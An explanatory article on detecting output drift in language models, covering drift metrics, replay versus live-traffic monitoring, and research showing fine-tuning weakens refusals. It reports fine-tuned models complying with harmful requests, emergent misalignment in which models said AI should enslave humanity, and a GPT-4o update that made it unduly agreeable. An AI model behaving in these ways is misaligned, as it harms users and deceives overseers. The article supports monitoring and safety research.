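# Monitoring output drift after fine-tuning: thresholds, anomaly scores and manipulated behaviour

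## What output drift is and how it is measured

Output drift is a change over time in the distribution of a language model's outputs, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline is an earlier version of the model, together with a sample of its outputs. Companies look for drift because they keep changing their models after release, often by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

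Suppose an online pharmacy uses a model to answer customers' questions. The model refuses 2% of requests before an update and 6% in the week after it. If the pharmacy treats every refusal as unacceptable, these percentages are failure rates. A failure rate is the share of outputs that a stated rule, a human reviewer or a judge model (another language model that grades the answers) marks as unacceptable. To track such figures each week, engineers usually reduce the comparison to an anomaly score, a single number for how far a model or a batch of outputs lies from the baseline. The simplest anomaly score here is the difference of four percentage points. A monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold.

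The update may not have caused the jump in refusals from 2% to 6%. Customers may have started asking about different things, or the model may now answer the same questions differently. It is also possible that the questions and the model stayed the same while something around them changed, such as the software that serves the model or the judge that counts the refusals.

### Separating the causes

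Write P(x) for the share of requests of kind x, and P(y|x) for the probability that the model gives output y to a request of kind x. The overall distribution of outputs is then

P(y) = Σₓ P(y|x) P(x)

A change in either factor moves the total. Suppose the pharmacy gets only two kinds of request, about delivery and about dosage, and the model refuses 1% of the former and 11% of the latter. With nine delivery questions to every dosage question, the overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. Now a flu outbreak pushes dosage questions up to half of the traffic. The same model, with the same habits, refuses 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%. A model that had really become more cautious could produce the identical headline figure:

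| Case | Delivery questions | Dosage questions | Overall refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% of traffic, 1% refused | 10% of traffic, 11% refused | 2% |
| Inputs changed, model unchanged | 50% of traffic, 1% refused | 50% of traffic, 11% refused | 6% |
| Model changed, inputs unchanged | 90% of traffic, 5% refused | 10% of traffic, 15% refused | 6% |

Often both factors move at once. With primes for the later period, the total change splits exactly into an input part and a model part:

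P′(y) − P(y) = Σₓ [P′(x) − P(x)] P(y|x) + Σₓ P′(x) [P′(y|x) − P(y|x)]

If dosage questions grow to 30% of traffic and the refusal rates rise to 3% and 13%, the input part is two points and the model part is two points. Weighting the model part by the old traffic instead of the new can give a somewhat different split. The method also depends on how finely the topics are divided. If customers move from asking about adult doses to asking about children's doses, a table with one row for "dosage" will attribute any resulting change in refusals to the model, even though only the questions changed.

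The formula also leaves out the judge. A monitor records the judge's labels, so a new judge can create apparent drift even when the model's answers stay the same. If the new judge labels about 4 of every 98 ordinary answers as refusals, the recorded rate rises from 2% to 6%. Using the same judge for the baseline and later answers avoids this problem, as does regrading the stored baseline answers with the new judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a constant judge doesn't have to be very good, because its biases cancel in the comparison unless the change is entirely of a kind it can't detect.

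Faults in the serving system have reportedly changed outputs in practice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a drop in the quality of Claude models' responses between August and early September of that year to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

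Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how much the model works through before it answers, and users soon complained that the assistant felt less intelligent. The company restored the old default on April 7, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported. A caching bug overlapped with this change. From April 16 to April 20, a new instruction in the system prompt (the standing text that the operator places before a conversation) made answers shorter and the code worse. Anthropic wrote that because each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, the combined effect looked like broad and inconsistent degradation, which was hard at first to distinguish from normal variation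 in user feedback. The company said that its API, through which other programs call the model directly, was unaffected, so a monitor that queried only the API would presumably have found nothing wrong.

### Replaying prompts and scoring live traffic

An operator can collect outputs for the comparison in two ways. The first is to replay a fixed prompt set, sending the same stored prompts to the old and new versions. This keeps P(x) constant. If the judge and settings also stay the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the model or the system that serves it. Replay also lets the operator compare outputs prompt by prompt, which takes fewer prompts than comparing two averages because variation in difficulty between prompts no longer adds noise.

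However, the prompts cover only what their author thought of. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's own tests missed the Claude Code problems partly because the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt change. Other reasons were that staff used different builds from the public ones, and that the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions. A replay that starts a fresh session for every prompt would never trigger such a bug.

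Scoring live traffic means grading a sample of real requests and the answers customers received. The operator can hold the judge and the sampling rule constant, but not the inputs, so the result is a change in P(y) as a whole and still needs the breakdown by topic. This method does cover the product as people use it, including stale sessions. Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of Claude Code is an example. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions by the assistant, such as opening or editing a file) and found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, though the symptoms match closely.

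Using both methods helps identify the cause of drift. If refusals rise in live traffic but stay flat on replay, a change in the inputs is the more likely cause, although the stored prompts may not cover the kinds of requests the model now refuses. An operator who still has the old version running can make a better comparison by sending it a random share of this week's requests, so that both versions receive the same mix.

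### Turning text into numbers

The usual measures of distance do not work on raw text. A model that samples its words will rarely write the same paragraph twice, so a word-for-word comparison would show near-total change every time. Evaluators therefore have to convert the answers first, and common conversions include labels, judge scores and embeddings. Labels sort each answer into a category such as "answered", "hedged" or "refused". Judge scores place it on a scale, such as harmfulness from 0 to 1. Embeddings are long lists of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby positions.

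Token probabilities make it possible to measure drift without examining finished text. A token is a word or part of one, and at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the probability that an answer opens with "Sorry" rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the output has drifted, and the change can be detected without sampling a thousand answers. Providers that expose these probabilities usually give their logarithms, called log probabilities. Many providers expose only a few of them or none.

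Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, define drift in terms of scores. A scoring function B assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of prompt and answer. Prompts, model and scoring function together produce a distribution of scores, and drift is the distance between two such distributions. The choice of B therefore determines which drift can be detected; a toxicity score, for example, will not register a wrong dosage.

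### The common distances

Three of the standard distances are computed from labels. Suppose the pharmacy's responses are 90% answered, 8% hedged and 2% refused at baseline (shares pᵢ), and 84%, 10% and 6% later (shares qᵢ).

**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.04) = 0.06

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same group of outcomes. Here the group is "hedged or refused", whose probability rose from 10% to 16%.

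**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with their midpoint, mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ), and averages the two results:

JS = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ) = ½ (0.0072) + ½ (0.0054) ≈ 0.0063

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to ln 2, about 0.69. It stays finite even when one distribution has no outputs in a category, because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

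**The population stability index**, familiar from credit scoring, weights each difference by the logarithm of the ratio:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = 0.0041 + 0.0045 + 0.0439 ≈ 0.053

Refusals account for more than four fifths of this total because they tripled, although the "answered" category moved by more points. This sensitivity to proportional change makes the index useful for detecting rare failures, but also fragile. It becomes infinite if a category is empty in one period, so users merge small categories or add a small count to each.

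The same data have now produced 0.06, 0.0063 and 0.053. All three values are correct, but a threshold tuned for one doesn't apply to the others.

Scores on a scale carry more information than labels, since they have an order and a spacing. Let a judge rate five baseline answers for harmfulness at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and five later answers at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Write F(s) and G(s) for the share of scores at or below s in the two samples. **The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic** is the largest vertical gap between these two curves:

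KS = maxₛ |F(s) − G(s)| = 0.2

At s = 0.2, for example, the curves stand at 0.6 and 0.4. **The Wasserstein distance** is the whole area between the curves:

W = ∫ |F(s) − G(s)| ds = (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.14

For two samples of equal size, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between corresponding scores after sorting both samples, which is why the sum has five terms. The difference between the two measures matters for safety. If a mild answer scored 0.5 replaces the one alarming answer scored 0.9, the Wasserstein distance falls from 0.14 to 0.06, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic stays at 0.2 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

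Embeddings have too many dimensions for such curves. **Maximum mean discrepancy** uses a similarity function k instead, and asks whether answers resemble others from their own period more than they resemble those from the other period:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are baseline answers and y and y′ later ones. To keep the arithmetic short, put two baseline answers at positions 0 and 1 on a line and two later answers at 1 and 2, with k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). Similarity is then 1 at distance zero, 0.607 at distance one and 0.135 at distance two. Within each period the average is 0.803 (counting each answer's similarity to itself), and across periods it is 0.587. So MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 1.174 = 0.432, and MMD is about 0.66. The result depends on k, and a large value does not tell anyone what changed. The answers may have become dangerous,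 or merely longer.

It is less clear how much the choice of distance matters in practice. Richter and colleagues compared the original Llama3-8B, a small open model, with seven variants: one with altered sampling settings, five fine-tuned on sets of ordinary instructions, and one with its safety training removed. Average toxicity, Wasserstein distance and the researchers' own distance, computed by a small neural network, rose and fell together. So a plain difference of means may work nearly as well as a more complex distance when a shift mostly moves the average.

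All of these numbers come from finite samples, and two samples from an unchanged model will almost never show exactly zero drift. On 50 requests in each period, the pharmacy's 2% and 6% are one refusal against three, a gap that chance often produces. On 1,000 requests each, they are 20 against 60, and the gap is more than four times its standard error. Kaplan gives the example of a study that reports a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. He argues that a reader cannot interpret that rise without knowing how much two runs of the same model would differ. He addresses this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is noise. In his experiments on two small open models, most of the noise came from the models' own variability and less from the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge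 would have.

### The 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known measurement of drift came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offered dated versions of the two models behind it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one from March 2023 and one from June. The researchers replayed the same prompts to both versions on eight tasks, with the randomness setting turned low. They gave each task a main measure, such as accuracy or the share of questions answered, and also recorded the length of the answers and how often the two versions disagreed. Some of the results, in percent:

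| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy numbers", correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Generated code runs as delivered and passes | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| The same code with non-code text removed | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

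The two models often moved in opposite directions. On the prime-number task, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version skipped the step-by-step working the prompt asked for. On a medical licensing exam, its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Average accuracy doesn't show this because new mistakes largely replaced old ones.

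The study also included something close to a null test, in which each version of GPT-3.5 was run twice on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of answers changed, which is several times more than this noise. On the same survey, GPT-4 went from answering 97.6% of the questions in March to 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions.

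Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) argued that the study showed a change only in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers had inferred. The early version of the study had marked code as failing when the June model wrapped it in formatting marks, without checking whether the code was correct. The revised version removed the extra text and found that GPT-4's code had improved (last row of the table), which supports the paper's argument.

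Their more serious complaint was that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. On that test GPT-4 fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, the figures reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly everything prime and the June version nearly everything composite, so neither was really testing for divisors. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, which gave the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. If the results on primes carried over, the March version scored about 70% on those composites and the June version nearly 100%. That 70% leaves part of the dispute open, because a model that always says "prime" would score 0% on composites. But the critics had left out composites with small factors and Chen's team had kept them in, so the March version may just have caught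 the easy ones. A fixed prompt set holds P(x) constant, but the measured drift still depends on which P(x) was chosen. The same two versions show a collapse on primes alone, a smaller fall on an even mix and an improvement on composites alone.

The objection holds against the claim that GPT-4 lost ability, but it does little against the claim that its outputs drifted. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a change of behaviour can break products built on the model. A program that expects bare code fails when it receives code in triple quotation marks, whether or not the model has lost ability. A format change can also make a model appear to improve. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, in part because the surrounding software could not parse the layout of the March version's answers. The comparison could not establish the cause of the drift, because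 OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed between the versions. Fine-tuning was a plausible cause, since it can alter behaviour on tasks the model was not fine-tuned for.

Testing a model on only two dates also reveals little about when a change happened. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tracked ChatGPT monthly and found that results changed between March and April and again between June and July, but held fairly steady in between. The score on a reading-comprehension benchmark fell from 58.07% to 48.20% between March and April. This pattern fits discrete updates better than gradual decay. An update may not change the model's name. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaplan summarises, tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

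### NIST's account of the state of practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists detecting performance degradation and drift as a barrier to monitoring whether a system still works as intended. The report draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Practitioners at the workshops asked how to tell when a model has become stale. One asked how drift monitoring is affected when operators intervene more quickly in response to its results. This is a reasonable concern, since every intervention produces a new model to compare.

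The report classes baselines and thresholds as a gap, meaning that the field has given them too little attention. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and some questioned whether anyone had established a baseline. After deployment, correct labels often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist, which is why many failure rates rely on a judge model. The report leaves open how often to measure and what event should prompt a new evaluation. Its evidence consists of testimony from practitioners and excerpts from papers. Rao and colleagues did not test any detection methods, and they do not recommend a particular distance or cut-off.

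Statistical methods from older machine learning are of limited help. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a position paper, argues for formal tests that control false alarms. It acknowledges that its framework does not yet cover generative models, whose outputs vary at random and whose prompts drift. The framework also assumes that the cases within each time window are independent draws from one distribution. A pharmacy's traffic will often violate that assumption even if no one changes the model, because it varies with weekends and flu seasons.

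## Why outputs often shift right after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes its probabilities, until the answers in a training set become more likely. Suppose the pharmacy collects 1,000 delivery questions with good answers and trains its model on them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective of such training as

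minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the original weights and Δθ is the change to them. Each example i consists of a system prompt sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and the desired answer aᵢ. The sum is the training loss. It has one term for each of the 1,000 examples, none of which is a dosage question or a request to forge a prescription. A model that has stopped refusing to help with forgery can therefore reach the same loss as one that still refuses.

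Training lowers the loss in small steps. In the simplest version, each step moves the weights by Δθ = −η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The effect on an answer y to some unrelated prompt x is approximately

Δ log p(y|x) ≈ ∇ log p(y|x) · Δθ

This product is zero only if the step is at right angles to the gradient for that answer. An exact right angle is unlikely because the model uses the same weights for delivery questions and forgery requests. For instance, if every training answer begins by helping the customer, the steps that make those openings more likely can also make a helpful opening more likely when a customer asks for a forged prescription.

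An experiment by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, supports this account. They replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions, with answers written by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Training that model on its own answers left it much less harmful than training it on the original ones with the same procedure. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the content or format of the original answers rather than the training procedure. This is consistent with the mathematics, because when a model samples answers from its own probabilities, the gradient averages to zero at the start, so training doesn't push the model in any consistent direction.

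Adding terms to the loss gives some protection. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of refusals into a harmless training set, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. That was still well above the original model's 5.5%, and using 1,000 examples did no better.

Customers keep using the old model while the new one trains, so they don't see the change build up. When the operator switches to the new weights, P(y|x) changes for every request at once, and the weekly failure rate shifts abruptly. Traffic usually changes more slowly, as customers' habits or the seasons change, so it moves the failure rate gradually. But an operator who moves a tenth of the traffic to the new model each day would turn a jump from 2% to 6% into a ten-day climb of 0.4 points a day. Traffic can also change suddenly. For example, a news story about a recalled drug could bring in many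 dosage questions overnight.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass over harmless data. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on the Dolly dataset raised it by 19.4 and 11.5 points, respectively. The researchers kept the system prompt the same before and after and set the randomness to zero, so neither a changed prompt nor random variation explains the increases. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples raised the share much more, from 1.8% to 88.8%.

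Later work found that harmless data can have nearly the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, which raised its rate of harmful compliance from 6.2% to 75.4%. They made five passes over the data, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Qi's team used. Qi's team had already found that both of those changes make the damage worse, so the settings may explain part of the difference. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, the rate was 2.4% after the same 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

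It is not obvious why training on everyday instructions should reach the weights that matter for refusals. If 100 directions in a space of a billion weights affect safety, a random update has on average one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation. For small changes, they approximate the loss of safety as

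Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's probabilities on safety prompts respond to a move in each direction. A few directions have large values in F, and most have values near zero. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by roughly

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

with g as the gradient at the start. Even when g almost misses the sensitive directions, the second term may not, because it describes how the gradient turns as the weights move. The displacement in the sensitive directions then grows as t². Since the damage depends on the square of the displacement, it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and doubling a short training run raises this lower bound sixteenfold. The proof assumes that safety depends on few directions, that the initial gradient nearly misses them, and that the curvature of the loss bends the path towards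 them.

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on several datasets. Another model graded their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. Some of the averages:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
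| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama-3.2-3B did not get worse after LoRA training on maths problems. The paper's overlap score measures how far an update extends into the sensitive directions. It mostly separated dangerous datasets from harmless ones when all the weights were trained, but it did not clearly track harm under LoRA. These results support the idea that only a few directions matter for safety. They provide little evidence about the fourth-power law, because comparing datasets does not test how damage grows with time.

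Guo and colleagues also find that safety depends on few directions, but they place the failure near the model's output. They argue that the model still recognises a harmful request, but fine-tuning disrupts the last stage, which turns that recognition into a refusal. Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is limited evidence for their account, because everything that determines the first word of an answer passes through the final layer. Their repair experiments are more persuasive. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tune. In one model, starting each answer with an apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% with no further training. Consistent with this account, *DataShield* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, harmful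 and harmless prompts remain clearly separable in a model's internal activations, while its tendency to comply rises.

Fine-tuning does not always make a model more harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models with LoRA on maths, science and reading tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes over the data and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended near where they started, the 4-billion model became safer, and only the 1-billion model was worse on average. LoRA can't fully explain these milder results, because Fraser and colleagues also used it and saw substantial increases in every case, including with a 7-billion model. Fraser's team trained on general instructions, while Vishnubhotla's used tasks with checkable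 answers and chose settings with performance on those tasks in mind. A company that fine-tunes for a specific job is probably closer to Vishnubhotla's setup.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset can make a model broadly harmful as well as weaken its refusals. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) discovered it when they trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models answered unrelated questions by saying, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the reported rate at roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

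Betley's team also ran two controls, one that trained on secure code and one that kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it for an educational purpose. Giordani (2025) reports in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect did not arise in either case, and Kaplan describes the educational version as having little effect. The educational control is more informative because its answers contain the same flaws. It is helpful to give a teacher flawed code on request, but not to slip it to someone who wanted working software. The flawed code therefore can't explain the broad change on its own; the context in which the model learned to supply it also matters.

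*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a replication with larger models. It compares GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models in their original form, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code with the same recipe. Alignment scores, based on 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

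Other replications found much less misalignment. According to Kaplan, Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and measured a misalignment rate of 0.68%, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. The rate doubled when the questions asked for answers in a structured data format. Kaplan also reports that Qwen 2.5 models were relatively unaffected in the original study, but Giordani lists Qwen2.5-Coder-32B among the models with the most pronounced effects. The programming version may have reacted differently from the general ones.

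The topic of the training data also affects how much outputs shift. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on several datasets. One dataset, a set of number sequences with sinister associations, was meant to cause emergent misalignment but did not do so in any of the models. In two runs on Llama 3.1 8B, training on insecure code led to 4.0% misaligned answers, while training on subtly wrong professional advice led to 29.2%. So a model that seems resistant to one harmful dataset may not be resistant to another.

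Giordani argues that narrow training weakens existing alignment instead of teaching the model something new, and Kaplan adopts this view. If they are right, emergent misalignment and weaker refusals may have a common cause. But weakened alignment alone doesn't explain why training on the same code had such a different effect when the user asked for it for educational purposes.

### Lost skills, and how common any of this is

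Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the training data doesn't cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Guo and colleagues' Llama model scored 68.6% before fine-tuning, 55.0% after 100 examples and 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would give 25%. They describe the early loss as mild, and it is far smaller than the 69-point rise in harmful compliance, but a drop of nearly 14 points would be serious for most products. Qwen2.5-7B lost about five points after 100 examples.

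LoRA prevented most of the loss. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 65.3% on MMLU and its reading comprehension had improved slightly. But models can still forget in other ways with LoRA. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions went on to answer open-ended safety prompts with a single character or word.

None of these experiments shows how often fine-tuned models drift in production. The researchers chose the models, training data and tests, often because damage seemed likely. Estimating the frequency would require sampling fine-tuned models that companies have deployed and comparing each with its baseline, using a stated threshold for drift. A vendor's figure for the percentage of models that drift is unsupported unless it is based on a primary study of this kind.

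Rates on harmful prompts are also a poor guide to the share of customers affected. If one request in 1,000 to the pharmacy is harmful, a rise in harmful compliance from 6.2% to 75.4% changes only about 0.07% of all answers. The overall failure rate would hardly move, even though the model had stopped refusing most harmful requests.

### Other causes of a jump on release day

Operators often change other things when they release new weights, and those changes alone may cause a jump on the day of the release. One is the prompt template. A chat model receives a single text in which markers separate the system prompt, the user's message and the answer, and it may behave differently if the markers differ from those in its training data. A new system prompt alone can also cause a jump. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers in Qi and colleagues' tests was 1.8%, 4.5% or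 5.5% depending on the system prompt, a spread almost as large as the pharmacy's jump from 2% to 6%.

Sampling settings can have a similar effect. Fraser and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and at 0.7, where it picks more randomly. The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference.

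An operator may also quantize the new model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues in which models were more vulnerable at 2 bits than at 4 or 8. New serving software can also introduce faults, like the infrastructure bugs that lowered Claude's quality in 2025.

Even an unchanged judge can create apparent drift, because its biases cancel only if it makes the same mistakes on both models' answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, marked many of the fine-tuned models' meaningless one-character answers, such as "B", as unsafe. The recorded harm rate rose because the models had stopped answering properly, even though these answers were harmless. Reading a sample of the answers would quickly reveal the problem.

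Finally, a launch can bring in new users. If the pharmacy emails every customer about its improved assistant, people who have never used it may arrive that morning with different questions. The traffic then changes abruptly on the same day as the weights.

### A comparison that separates the causes

To isolate the effect of the weights, the operator can serve the old and new weights side by side on the same prompts, with the same template, sampling settings, quantization, software and judge. Running the old weights under both the old and new settings measures the effect of the other changes.

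This still does not show whether something in the training data caused the damage or whether almost any fine-tune would have caused it. To tell the two apart, the operator needs a matched benign control, which is a model fine-tuned on harmless data with the same recipe. The recipe includes the starting model, the number and length of the examples, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the choice between LoRA and full training.

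Suppose the pharmacy's failure rate rose from 2% to 6% at the release, and it now runs four versions on the same sample of this week's prompts:

| Weights | Settings and software | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2.5% |
| Old | New | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | New | 4.5% |
| New | New | 6.0% |

The old model with its old settings now fails 2.5% of the time instead of 2%, so the change in traffic accounts for half a percentage point. The new settings add another half point. Fine-tuning itself adds 1.5 points, and the content of the pharmacy's own data adds the last 1.5. This is not the only possible split, because a new template might raise the failure rate more with the new weights than with the old ones. Running the new weights with the old settings would show whether it does.

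Detecting such small differences requires a large sample. A gap of 1.5 points is less than twice its standard error with 1,000 prompts for each version, but more than three times with 5,000. More prompts still don't remove the variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. After four passes over the data, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the run. A single control run could therefore mislead, and several runs with different seeds would give a range to compare against.

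Springer and colleagues' results show how much a control can change the interpretation. With all weights trained, bad medical advice raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score by 2.62 points, but 100 maths problems raised it by 2.18, so the bad advice may not explain the whole rise. In Llama-3.2-3B, the bad advice raised the score by 2.54 and the maths problems by 0.27. The comparison is rough because maths problems differ from medical advice in much more than harmfulness. Correct medical advice would make a better control. The choice of harmless examples also matters. Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.70 after training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients most resembled those of harmful data, against 1.76 for 100 random ones.

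## The view that any change should be reported

The pharmacy in the earlier examples knows when it releases new weights, but API customers usually don't know when a model has changed, because the provider can alter the weights, the system prompt or the serving software and keep the model's name. Some researchers therefore want a monitor that reports any change in the outputs, whatever its cause. Others would monitor only chosen behaviours, the model's internal state or the fine-tuning job.

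*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a provider should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, even a change of hardware, because people continue to rely on a model after they have tested it. Developers build software around a model's behaviour and don't want an update to break it. Researchers need others to be able to repeat their experiments. Regulators assess a model once and assume that the provider keeps serving the same model.

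*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the problems that arise when changes go unreported. If someone fails to repeat a published result, the result may have been wrong, the second test may have differed from the first, or the provider may have changed the model. Nobody can tell which from the model's name alone. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still held. An auditor who certifies a model before its release has a similar problem, because the certificate is of little use if the public gets a different model.

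Providers' own documents don't give outsiders enough information to track changes in a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. Eight kept public release notes, but these recorded launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of an existing model. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the API was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Six of the nine companies also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so, which means independent testers may breach them.

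### The hypothesis of no difference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this demand into a statistical test. Let P(y|x) be the probability that a trusted reference gives completion y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) the same probability for the API under test. The reference can be a copy of the published weights, or the same API at an earlier date. The prompts come from a fixed list, with π(x) as the share of prompt x. The null hypothesis, which the test rejects only on strong evidence, is

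H₀: π(x) P(y|x) = π(x) Q(y|x) for every x and y

or P = Q for short. It makes no allowance for small differences. The test rejects it when the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if P = Q, falls below a chosen level α such as 0.05. The hypothesis covers only the prompts on the list, so it is narrower than the demand that nothing at all should change.

Since sampled answers rarely repeat word for word, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, with a similarity function based on the Hamming distance:

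k(y, y′) = number of positions at which y and y′ have the same token

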